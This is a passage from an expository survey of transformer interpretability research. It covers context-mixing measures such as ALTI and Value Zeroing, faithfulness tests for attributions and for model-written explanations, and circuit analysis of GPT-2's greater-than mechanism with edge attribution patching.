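The Barcelona group kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, call their method ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It starts from Kobayashi's decomposition of the attention block's output $y_i$ into one vector per input token, here written $T_i(x_j)$. It then scores each of these vectors by how close it is to the output:

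$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij}\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik}\big)}$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ stands for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output is (4, 2) and the three tokens contribute (3, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output's length is 4 + 2 = 6. The first vector is 1 + 1 = 2 away from the output, and the other two are each 5 away. Subtracting these distances from 6 leaves 4, 1 and 1, so the contributions are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

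Ferrando and colleagues preferred distance to length for two reasons. Length does not capture direction, and in these models the contributed vectors point in quite different directions. A few dimensions also have extremely large values, and the usual Euclidean length exaggerates their effect by squaring them.

Direction matters when a token's vector points against the output. If the three vectors were (5, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the output would again be (4, 2). A norm-based score would treat (−1, 0) the same as (1, 0). ALTI gives (−1, 0) a score of zero because its distance from the output, 7, exceeds the output's length, and the other two tokens get 4/5 and 1/5. This avoids counting opposition as support, but a token can then change the output and still score zero.

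ALTI multiplies the contribution matrices from all layers, just as rollout multiplies attention matrices. It requires no assumed share for the residual connection, because that is already part of each token's own vector. In one of several common tests of attribution methods, Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer. On film reviews, BERT's probability fell by an average of 0.317 with ALTI's scores, 0.223 with the best gradient method and 0.074 with rollout. On subject-verb agreement, the figures were 0.372, 0.317 and 0.108. Most of the improvement came from using distance, since the fall on film reviews was only 0.134 when the team multiplied norm-based scores across layers instead.

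The method also gave more consistent scores than gradients across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. But it stops before the final classifier, so it gives the same scores for a positive verdict as for a negative one. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extends ALTI to translation models to separate the influence of the source sentence from that of the words already translated. Later work from Barcelona uses ALTI-style scores to graph the information flow behind a single prediction.

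### Value Zeroing

None of these methods includes the feed-forward block, which contains most of the parameters in a transformer layer. Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues in Tilburg and Amsterdam addressed this with Value Zeroing, which they introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). To measure how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$ in a given layer, they

1. run the layer as usual and save its output at position $i$, $\tilde{x}_i$;
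2. set the value vectors of token $j$ to zero in every head, leaving all queries and keys as they were;
3. run the layer again, including the feed-forward block, to get a new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$;
4. take the cosine distance between the two outputs as the score:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

They do not delete the token outright, because that would also remove its key and so change how much attention the other tokens receive.

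The example with the output (4, 2), simplified by leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward block, shows how Value Zeroing can differ from ALTI. Zeroing the second token's value removes (1, 0) and leaves (3, 2), at a cosine distance of 0.008 from the original output. Zeroing the third token's value leaves (4, 1), at a distance of 0.024. ALTI rated the two tokens equally, but Value Zeroing gives the third a score three times as high because removing its value changes the output's direction more.

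Value Zeroing also avoids weighing attention against the residual connection. The Tilburg team argue that Kobayashi's low figures for mixing are misleading, because the residual connection carries a vector that earlier layers have already mixed. It does, but this doesn't contradict the figures, which describe what each layer adds. Value Zeroing measures something narrower, which is how much each token contributes through attention. Replacing a value with zero is also as arbitrary here as in other ablations.

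The team ran three evaluations on number agreement, using 4,276 English sentences in which a single cue word determines the right form of a target word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the cue is "pictures" and the target is "do". They masked the target and tested BERT, which had 96% accuracy as released and 99% after further training on half of the sentences.

The first evaluation measured the share of each method's total score that went to the cue word. Value Zeroing gave the cue word a larger share than the other mixing measures did across all layers. Raw attention gave it a smaller share than random scores would have.

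For the second evaluation, the team trained probes to recover grammatical number from the masked position at each layer, and scored them with Voita and Titov's online code. They then checked whether number was easier to recover in the layers where a method gave the cue more weight. The third evaluation compared each method's scores, combined across layers by rollout, with the effect of blanking out each word. In each table cell, the first figure is for BERT as released and the second is for BERT after further training.

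| Method | Correlation with probing | Correlation with blank-out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norm-based, attention only | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norm-based, whole attention block | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing comes first in both columns, but the probing result is weaker evidence than it looks. Grammatical number became steadily easier to recover with each layer, so any score that grew with depth would have correlated almost perfectly. Gradient multiplied by input, which gives the cue higher scores in the early layers, had correlations of −0.96 and −0.99 for the opposite reason. The team concluded that gradients are unreliable for studying individual layers, but the figures are equally consistent with the model using the cue early while the cue's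 effect on the masked position builds up gradually.

The blank-out test measures an effect on the model's output and does not depend on a trend across layers. But Value Zeroing's highest correlation with the blank-out scores is only 0.31, which leaves most of the variation in those scores unexplained.

### Comparing methods without a ground truth

The Tilburg team acknowledge that their evaluations are not definitive, because nobody knows the true amount of mixing in BERT. The published comparisons also disagree. Rollout of raw attention had a correlation of 0.71 with blank-out in Amsterdam's six-layer model but −0.10 in BERT, although both studies used number agreement. ALTI beat every other method in Barcelona's tests, but in Tilburg's blank-out test on BERT as released, the simpler norm-based score for attention alone did slightly better than ALTI (0.19 against 0.17). In each of the three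 studies, the researchers' own new methods performed best.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different quantities. Norms measure the length of the vector a token adds, gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of removing a token's content in one layer. A token can score high on one and low on another without either score being wrong. Blank-out cannot resolve the disagreement for individual layers because it changes the input and records only the final answer. It also gives the model an unusual input, an ordinary sentence with an unknown word in the middle.

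One alternative is to train a network on a task with a known solution. Jumelet and Zuidema did this with nested brackets, but the ranking of methods changed when they moved to real sentences. Most researchers therefore still compare methods by their effect on the output. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses such tests on Llama-3.1-8B and includes rollout among its baselines, and *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) includes Value Zeroing in its comparison.

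Raw attention did worse than random scores at finding the cue word, which is enough to reject it as a guide to which word BERT uses for agreement. A positive claim about a model needs more support. It is credible when a method finds a pattern that is absent from the same network with random weights, and when changing the words in question also changes the output. The choice of method then matters less because the conclusion no longer depends on the exact scores.

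### Spoken French and competing cues

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues made both of these checks in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023). In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same. To spell the word correctly in "Elle a perdu les livres" (she lost the books), a speech recognition model has to use the article "les". The team collected 1,000 such recordings, all of which their models had transcribed correctly. A word lasted about 19 audio frames on average, so they zeroed the value vectors of all its frames together.

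They compared two speech models, XLSR-53 and Whisper. XLSR-53 has only an encoder, which turns sound directly into text. In this model, the article contributed most to the noun in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15, while its contribution was low and flat in a version with random weights. A probe for grammatical number also improved sharply around layer 10. Whisper has an encoder for the sound and a decoder that writes the text word by word. Its encoder mixed little of the spoken article into the noun, and its decoder relied on the written "les" it had already produced.

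The team then silenced the article in the recording, which made XLSR much less confident about the noun's spelling but had little effect on Whisper. Replacing the written article in Whisper's decoder with an unknown token sharply reduced Whisper's confidence. The probe was almost perfect on the decoder even when the decoder's weights were random, probably because it recognised the word itself, so it would have been no help there. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) applies Value Zeroing to a similar question, whether models that transcribe speech before translating it draw on the sound or on their own transcript.

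*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) studied a harder case than agreement between two words, which has only one cue to find. It used short biographies with two to six cues to a person's gender, such as a first name, "actor" and "he". The model had to predict the last pronoun, and any one of the cues would have been enough. According to Value Zeroing, BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the names with pronouns. Norm-based scores agreed with Value Zeroing, but raw attention and rollout showed no consistent pattern.

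To see whether the predictions depended on the same cues, Amirzadeh and colleagues used activation patching. They wrote a copy of each biography with every gender cue reversed and inserted the copy's value vectors into the original run, one word and one layer at a time. The probability of the correct pronoun fell most when they patched early cues in BERT and late cues in GPT-2, in line with Value Zeroing. Both tests leave the attention weights in the altered layer unchanged, so neither would detect a cue that works by changing those weights.

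## Copenhagen's tests of whether explanations are faithful

The researchers who proposed the mixing measures also chose the tests for them, and their own methods usually scored best. At the University of Copenhagen, Isabelle Augenstein, Pepa Atanasova and their colleagues worked mainly on the tests. They first tested attribution methods that others had invented, and later tested explanations that models write themselves in ordinary sentences.

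### Five properties of word scores

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compares nine methods that score each word for its contribution to a classifier's decision. Six use gradients. The gradient for a word contains one number for each dimension of the word's vector, and the study reduced these numbers to a single score in two ways, by taking their average and by taking the length of the vector they form. The other three methods use the classifier's output. Occlusion sets one word at a time to zero and records how the output changes, Shapley sampling averages a word's effect over random combinations of words, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered versions of one text.

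The team applied these methods to BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text. The models classified sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They also classified the sentiment of texts in two other datasets, one of film reviews and one of tweets. In all three datasets, people had marked the words that justify the right answer. The film reviews averaged 835 tokens and the other texts fewer than 30.

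| Property | What it describes | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rationales | Whether the highest-scoring words are the ones people marked | Average precision of the ranking |
| Confidence indication | Whether the scores reveal how sure the model was | Error in predicting the model's confidence from the scores |
| Faithfulness | Whether the model needs the highest-scoring words | Performance as those words disappear |
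| Rationale consistency | Whether two copies of a model with similar activations get similar scores for a text | Rank correlation between the two kinds of difference |
| Dataset consistency | Whether two texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar scores | The same correlation |

Agreement with people measures plausibility, and one result in the study shows why it cannot replace faithfulness. An LSTM with random weights was useless at e-SNLI, but its gradient scores reached an agreement of 0.41 with the human marks, compared with 0.30 for random scores and 0.50 for the trained LSTM. More than half of the trained model's advantage over random scores therefore required no training on the task.

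To measure faithfulness, the team ranked the words in each text by their scores and replaced the top 10% with a mask token, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. They measured the model's performance at each step and took the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{AUC-TP} = \mathrm{AUC}\Big(\big\{\,\big(i,\ P(M(X^{\omega^i}))\big) : i = 0, 10, \dots, 100\,\big\}\Big)$$

Here $X^{\omega^i}$ is the test set without the top $i$% of words according to method $\omega$, $M$ is the model and $P$ its performance. The paper's formula uses the drop in performance, which would make a larger area better. But in its results, lower scores are better, which fits the version above. Suppose a model's performance falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when half the words are masked, and to 0.3 when all of them are. With straight lines between these points, the area is 50. If performance were still 0.8 at the halfway point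 because the method had ranked less important words first, the area would be 70.

These are the areas for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Gradient, length | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Gradient × input, length | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient × input, average | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
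| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |

The best gradient methods clearly beat the rest on the short texts, but no method was meaningfully better than random scores on the film reviews. How the gradient was reduced to one number mattered as much as the choice of method. Gradient × input was among the best methods when scored by the vector's length, but no better than chance when scored by the average of its components. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between words, but that cannot be the whole reason, because averaging hardly affected the plain gradient.

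Across all five properties, a gradient method that used the length came first in seven of the nine combinations of task and architecture, and LIME came first in the other two. Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion were better at indicating confidence, as expected of methods that record changes in the output. But Shapley sampling needed about 330 times as many operations as a gradient method on e-SNLI, and about 4,500 times as many on the film reviews.

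The study also concludes that explanations are more faithful for the convolutional network than for BERT, perhaps because its architecture is simple. On e-SNLI, the convolutional network's best area was 31.55, against 37.05 for BERT. However, its performance started lower, at 0.77 against 0.89. Measuring the area as a drop from each model's starting performance gives about 45 for the convolutional network and 52 for BERT, which would make BERT's explanations the more faithful.

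The group used three of the properties as training signals in a follow-up study, included as a chapter in Atanasova's *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022). A model learned to select sentences as its explanation and to make the selection faithful, consistent across texts and indicative of its confidence. However, a property used in training is no longer an independent test of the model's explanations.

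### Masked texts and known answers

A text in which most words are mask tokens is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's performance may fall because the input is strange rather than because it has lost the words it relied on. Sun and colleagues, also in Copenhagen, list this as a basic limitation of such tests, along with the lack of any correct explanation to compare the scores with. The comparison with random scores removes part of the problem, since every method masks the same number of words at each step, but masking some words may leave a stranger text than masking others. Retraining the model on masked texts makes them familiar, but it means testing a different model.

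They instead create cases in which the source of the answer is known. For example, a model answers "Newport" from memory when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The researchers then add a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should give the passage high scores and rank "Ankara" near the top.

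They built four situations of this kind: a passage that contradicts the model's memory, an irrelevant passage with a distracting answer, two contradicting passages with different answers, and one passage of each type. They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B.

Three of the explanation methods were standard: masking each token in turn, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from an empty text to the real one) and the attention weights of one head in the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is based on circuit research. It calculates how much each attention head directly raises the logit of the model's answer over that of the rival answer, selects the head with the largest difference, and uses that head's attention weights as the scores.

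MechLight did best overall. With one contradicting passage, its median reciprocal rank for the answer token was 0.345, or about third place, compared with 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for masking. But MechLight requires both candidate answers, and outside a designed test there may be no obvious second candidate.

The scores were much less useful for telling where an answer came from. The five highest scores from masking removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used memory or a contradicting passage, compared with 16.5% for MechLight and about 9% for the other two methods. With two passages, even MechLight removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used. In long texts, masking and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even when the passages were swapped. The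 study cannot establish whether this bias comes from the models or from the explanation methods.

Sun and colleagues are surprised that integrated gradients and attention did so badly, because both had scored well on faithfulness tests. In the same paper, they take the success of masking and MechLight as support for a link between faithfulness and usefulness. The poor results of integrated gradients and attention are a reason to doubt that link, at least for faithfulness as masking tests measure it.

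A score for each word also leaves out relations between words. In fact-checking, for example, the match between a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence may matter more than either occurrence alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a Copenhagen thesis, distinguishes three types of explanation, which highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens, or longer spans. A pairwise explanation is a matrix whose entry $a_{ij}$ scores tokens $i$ and $j$ together. The thesis includes a framework, first published in 2025, for evaluating all three types with common measures. One measure is simulatability, or how well someone can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation.

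### Explanations in the model's own words

A model can also explain its answer in a sentence. This sentence often contains words that were not in the input, so it provides no ranking of input words to guide masking. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces two tests that do not need such a ranking.

The counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase $W$ into the input $x$ to produce $x'$. If the insertion changes the answer, it must be part of the reason for the new answer, so the new explanation should mention it. The explanation counts as unfaithful if

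$$\text{answer}(x') \neq \text{answer}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap \text{explanation}(x') = \varnothing$$

A second network, the editor, generates the insertions. It learns to fill gaps of one to three tokens in a text, given the answer that the tested model predicts for that text. The researchers then give it a different target answer and use it to produce four candidate insertions at each of four random positions. As a baseline, they insert random adjectives and adverbs.

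In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a musician in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model predicts that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, and its explanation is that not all men are tall. When the editor changes the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the prediction changes to "contradiction". The obvious reason is that the suit is black, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

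The reconstruction test checks whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same answer. Most e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so X and Y can be extracted and used as a new pair of sentences. In one case, the model predicted that people talking outside a building were not necessarily having a chat before going in to work, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second follows from the first.

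The team also used CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with three options, and ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense. They tested four versions of the language model T5. Some versions used one network for both the answer and the explanation, while others used two. Only some wrote the explanation for a given answer. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages of test cases in which the four versions gave an unfaithful explanation.

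| Dataset | Editor alone | Editor and random words | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 22.75–27.39 | 31.05–37.04 | 7.7–9.7 |
| CoS-E | 38.62–46.38 | 48.62–59.04 | not possible |
| ComVE | 31.40–39.50 | 42.90–51.90 | 22.7–40.3 |

The highest figure for the editor alone is 46.38%, because the editor changed 53.83% of the model's answers and the explanation left out the insertion in 86.17% of those cases. The overall percentage therefore depends on how good the editor is, and adding the random words raised it to 59.04%. The low figures for reconstruction on e-SNLI are partly due to coverage, since the researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs. Between 17% and 24% of the rebuilt inputs led to a different answer.

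The tests can rank models differently. On ComVE, the single-network version that wrote explanations for a given answer had the lowest rate of unfaithful explanations in the counterfactual test (42.9%) but the highest in the reconstruction test (40.3%).

An automatic check for the inserted words could miss paraphrases, but one of the researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases. A more serious problem is that an insertion can change the answer indirectly. In another case, the input describes two women having drinks at a bar, and the model correctly answers that "Three women are at a bar" contradicts this. With "together" inserted after "are", the model answers that the sentence follows from the input and gives the explanation "Two women are three women". The test labels this explanation unfaithful because it doesn't mention "together". But if the extra word made the model overlook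 the numbers, the absurd explanation may describe its mistake quite accurately. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge such indirect effects and assume that they are rare, but did not measure them.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), of Heidelberg University, argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests do not measure faithfulness. They point out that the tests compare only a model's outputs, not how it produces them. A model might generate its answers and explanations through separate pathways that share no parameters and still give matching outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore call the tests measures of self-consistency, which they regard as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

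If they are right, passing a test is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, but failing one still counts against the explanation. Their objection therefore does not overturn the high failure rates from Copenhagen, although indirect effects like the one with "together" may inflate those rates.

The two also ran eight existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. Some of that spread is expected, because the 65% is for explanations written after the answer and the 1% is for reasoning written before it. GPT-2 is a clearer example of how scores depend on the test. Its answers hardly change when its input does, so it scored close to 100% on tests that reward a stable answer and close to 0% on tests that reward a changed one.

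Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every input token by masking random sets of tokens, then divides by the total so that the two outputs are comparable:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i \lvert \phi_i \rvert}, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(C_{\text{answer}},\ C_{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

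The vector $C_{\text{answer}}$ contains these ratios for the answer, and $C_{\text{explanation}}$ contains their averages over the words of the explanation. If three input tokens contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is 0.46, whereas identical contributions would give 1.

Models tuned for chat generally had higher scores than their base versions. On e-SNLI, for example, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version 0.13. The counterfactual test agreed with CC-SHAP more often than the other existing tests did. CC-SHAP needs no editor and varies little between runs, but it takes about four minutes per example. It also relies on masked inputs, so the objection about unfamiliar texts applies to it too. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that it measures self-consistency, though it does so closer to the model's internal workings.

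They also mention a revised counterfactual test by Siegel and colleagues (2024), which compares the model's probabilities before and after the insertion instead of only its chosen answers. This makes the test more sensitive, but it still measures only outputs.

### Removing knowledge from the weights

Later work from Copenhagen moved closer to the Heidelberg position. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes both CC-SHAP and tests that edit text as contextual tests, and compares them with a parametric test, which changes the model's weights. The explanations tested are chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer.

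Four of the contextual tests alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. The score is how much the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall suggests that the chain is faithful in every test except paraphrasing, where the answer should stay the same.

Suppose a model is asked for a good way to improve one's health and chooses a spa trip, after writing that rest is good for health. Deleting that sentence may have no effect on the answer, because the model still has the fact in its weights. A contextual test would then count against the chain, even if the sentence describes exactly the knowledge the model used. The parametric test, which Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to remove the fact itself. For each reasoning step, it trains a copy of the model to forget the step's content words by minimising

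$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the copy gives to the step's words, divided by the probability that the original model gives to them, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The first term shrinks as the copy becomes less likely to produce those words. The second keeps the copy's predictions on unrelated reasoning steps close to the original's. The researchers then ask the question again. If the chain has $T$ steps, $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ is the answer after the model has unlearned step $i$, the score is

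$$\mathrm{ff}_{\text{cont}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y^{(i)} \neq y\,\big]$$

If unlearning only one of four steps changes the answer, the score is 0.25. The original version of the test counted the whole chain as faithful if any step had this effect.

This intervention affects knowledge that the model can use without reading it in the chain, which an edit to the text does not. But it covers only knowledge stated in the chain. If a hint in the question determined the answer and the chain never mentioned it, the parametric test would have nothing to unlearn. Counterfactual insertions are designed to detect such unmentioned influences. The parametric test is also unsuitable for mathematics and code, because unlearning a number or an operator could damage unrelated calculations. It takes about 20 minutes per example, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting a chain short.

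To find out whether the two kinds of test reward the same thing, Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on one and measured the effect on the other. They sampled 40 chains for each question and scored them with a single test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with multiple-choice questions on science (OpenBookQA) and logic (LogiQA).

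Training on one kind of test usually improved scores on the other. Training on a contextual test raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%). Training on the parametric test raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The researchers conclude that the parametric test is the more reliable training target, but their LogiQA count leaves out Llama trained by imitation, where four of the five contextual scores fell. The count for the contextual tests includes that model. Including it for the parametric test as well gives 48 of 60 cases (80%), so the counts don't show that either direction is more reliable.

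The contextual tests did not always agree either. Training a model on one of the four tests that alter the chain raised its score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training a model to react to inserted mistakes lowered its paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense, since the mistakes test rewards sensitivity to changes in the chain, while the paraphrasing test rewards stability.

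A shared improvement does not necessarily mean that the chains reported the model's reasoning better. Every trained model also answered more OpenBookQA questions correctly. In the spa example, Qwen chose the right option before training but wrote that a spa trip might not improve general health. After training, it cited the fact about rest. The new chain supports the answer much better, but training may have changed how the model reaches the answer as well as how it explains it.

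## Circuit finding in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's work on circuits, like its work on diagnostic classifiers, started with arithmetic. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked for the part of GPT-2 small that compares two numbers. Michael Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam and Ollie Liu at the University of Southern California, but both did the work in REMIX, a programme at Redwood Research. Alexandre Variengien, who had helped to find the indirect object circuit, supervised them while he was an intern there.

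### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should continue with a two-digit number above 32. The team generated 10,000 such prompts from 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", with start years from 02 to 98. They left out years that GPT-2 reads as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would never normally see 17 followed by 00. For a start year YY, they measured

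$$\sum_{y > \mathrm{YY}} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le \mathrm{YY}} p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the end year $y$. The score is 1 if all the probability goes to later years, and GPT-2 averaged 0.817. Its probabilities jump right after the start year and drop again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars in its training text lasted longer.

The researchers made the contrast prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which raises the probability of wrong answers. As in the indirect object study, the team patched one route at a time, for example from a feed-forward block straight to the output layer, while later layers still received the block's normal output. This method can find only components that respond differently to the two prompts, so the result depends on the choice of 01.

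The largest direct effects came from GPT-2's last four feed-forward blocks (layers 8 to 11, counting from 0) and one attention head in layer 9. A feed-forward block cannot read other positions, so another component must bring the start year to the end of the sentence. The team patched the routes into these blocks and found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8.

The heads attend to the start year. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs, the start year was the highest-scoring token, so the heads apparently copy "32" to the last position. Blocks 9 and 10 then raise the scores of years above 32, and block 11 raises roughly the next 50 years. Block 8 works mainly through the later blocks. Patching those indirect routes lowered performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct route to the output. For block 10, the direct route mattered more (56%, compared with 16% for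 the indirect routes).

The comparison is spread over many of block 10's 3,072 neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores and can vary only the pattern's strength, so no single neuron can move the cut-off from 32 to 57. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than.

The vectors entering the feed-forward blocks are also ordered by start year, like an internal number line, but removing the dimensions that show this order had little effect. Removing all the information about the year that a linear classifier could extract from the heads' output lowered the score only from 0.817 to 0.647. A probe would have found the number line easily, but the number line would have been a poor explanation of how GPT-2 does the task.

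To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues gave the normal prompt only to the connections in the circuit and the 01 prompt to everything else. This gave a score of 0.727, about 89% of the original score. When they did the reverse, the score fell to −0.366.

They also tried other prompts:

| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | A later year, correctly | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
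| A price that ranges from 1732 dollars to 17.. | A higher price, correctly | Recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | A higher number, correctly | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more feed-forward block and two more heads |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32, wrongly | GPT-2 uses other components |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | A later year, wrongly | GPT-2 uses the same circuit |

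The last two rows are evidence against GPT-2 having a general ability to compare numbers. It doesn't use the circuit on some tasks where it would help, and it gets other tasks wrong because it uses the circuit. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. The feed-forward blocks could have memorised which two-digit numbers come after which others, but GPT-2 would still have to recognise the kind of sentence and find the right number to look up.

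### Scoring every connection at once

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and patching them one by one takes a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from two runs and one gradient calculation. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

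Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the contrast prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The formula multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient on the normal prompt, so it is inaccurate when the gradient changes between the two outputs.

Suppose the loss is $\max(0, z-1)$, and patching moves $z$ from 0 to 2, which raises the loss from 0 to 1. The gradient at $z = 0$ is 0, so the connection gets a score of 2 × 0 = 0. Averaging the gradient along the path corrects this. At the midpoints of four equal steps (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75), the gradients are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so the score becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the true change in loss.

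Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea, already in use as integrated gradients for scoring words, to connections. Their score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the normal and contrast prompts. The method runs the model on $m$ blends of the two prompts. It uses the end of each step instead of the midpoint, so with the team's choice of $m = 5$ the example above would score 0.8. In a real model, the score is also approximate because blending the inputs evenly does not move every internal activation in a straight line.

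Averaging also works when researchers measure the effect of patching by how far the model's whole output distribution moves from its normal one, using the KL divergence. On the normal prompt this distance is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero and the original method would score every connection 0. Averaging gradients over the blended prompts avoids this problem.

The Amsterdam and Technion team compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections, or up to 2,000 where needed, and measured faithfulness as

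$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_{\text{full}} - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m_C$ is the circuit's performance, $m_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's, and $m_\varnothing$ is the model's performance when every connection carries activations from the contrast prompt. In the table, "simple" means edge attribution patching and "averaged" means the version with integrated gradients.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
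|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Real patching soon passes 0.8, while both gradient methods level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Both gradient methods pass 0.8 but trail real patching in circuits of up to 500 connections |
| Greater-than | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or above | Averaged leads simple by about 0.1 in small circuits |
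| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | Averaged leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | Simple fails completely below 1,000 connections |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | Averaged with KL divergence reaches 1 by 2,000 connections, when simple is about halfway |

On the indirect object task, the gradient methods did worse than real patching only when the team used the difference between the two names' logits. With KL divergence, the averaged method did as well as real patching.

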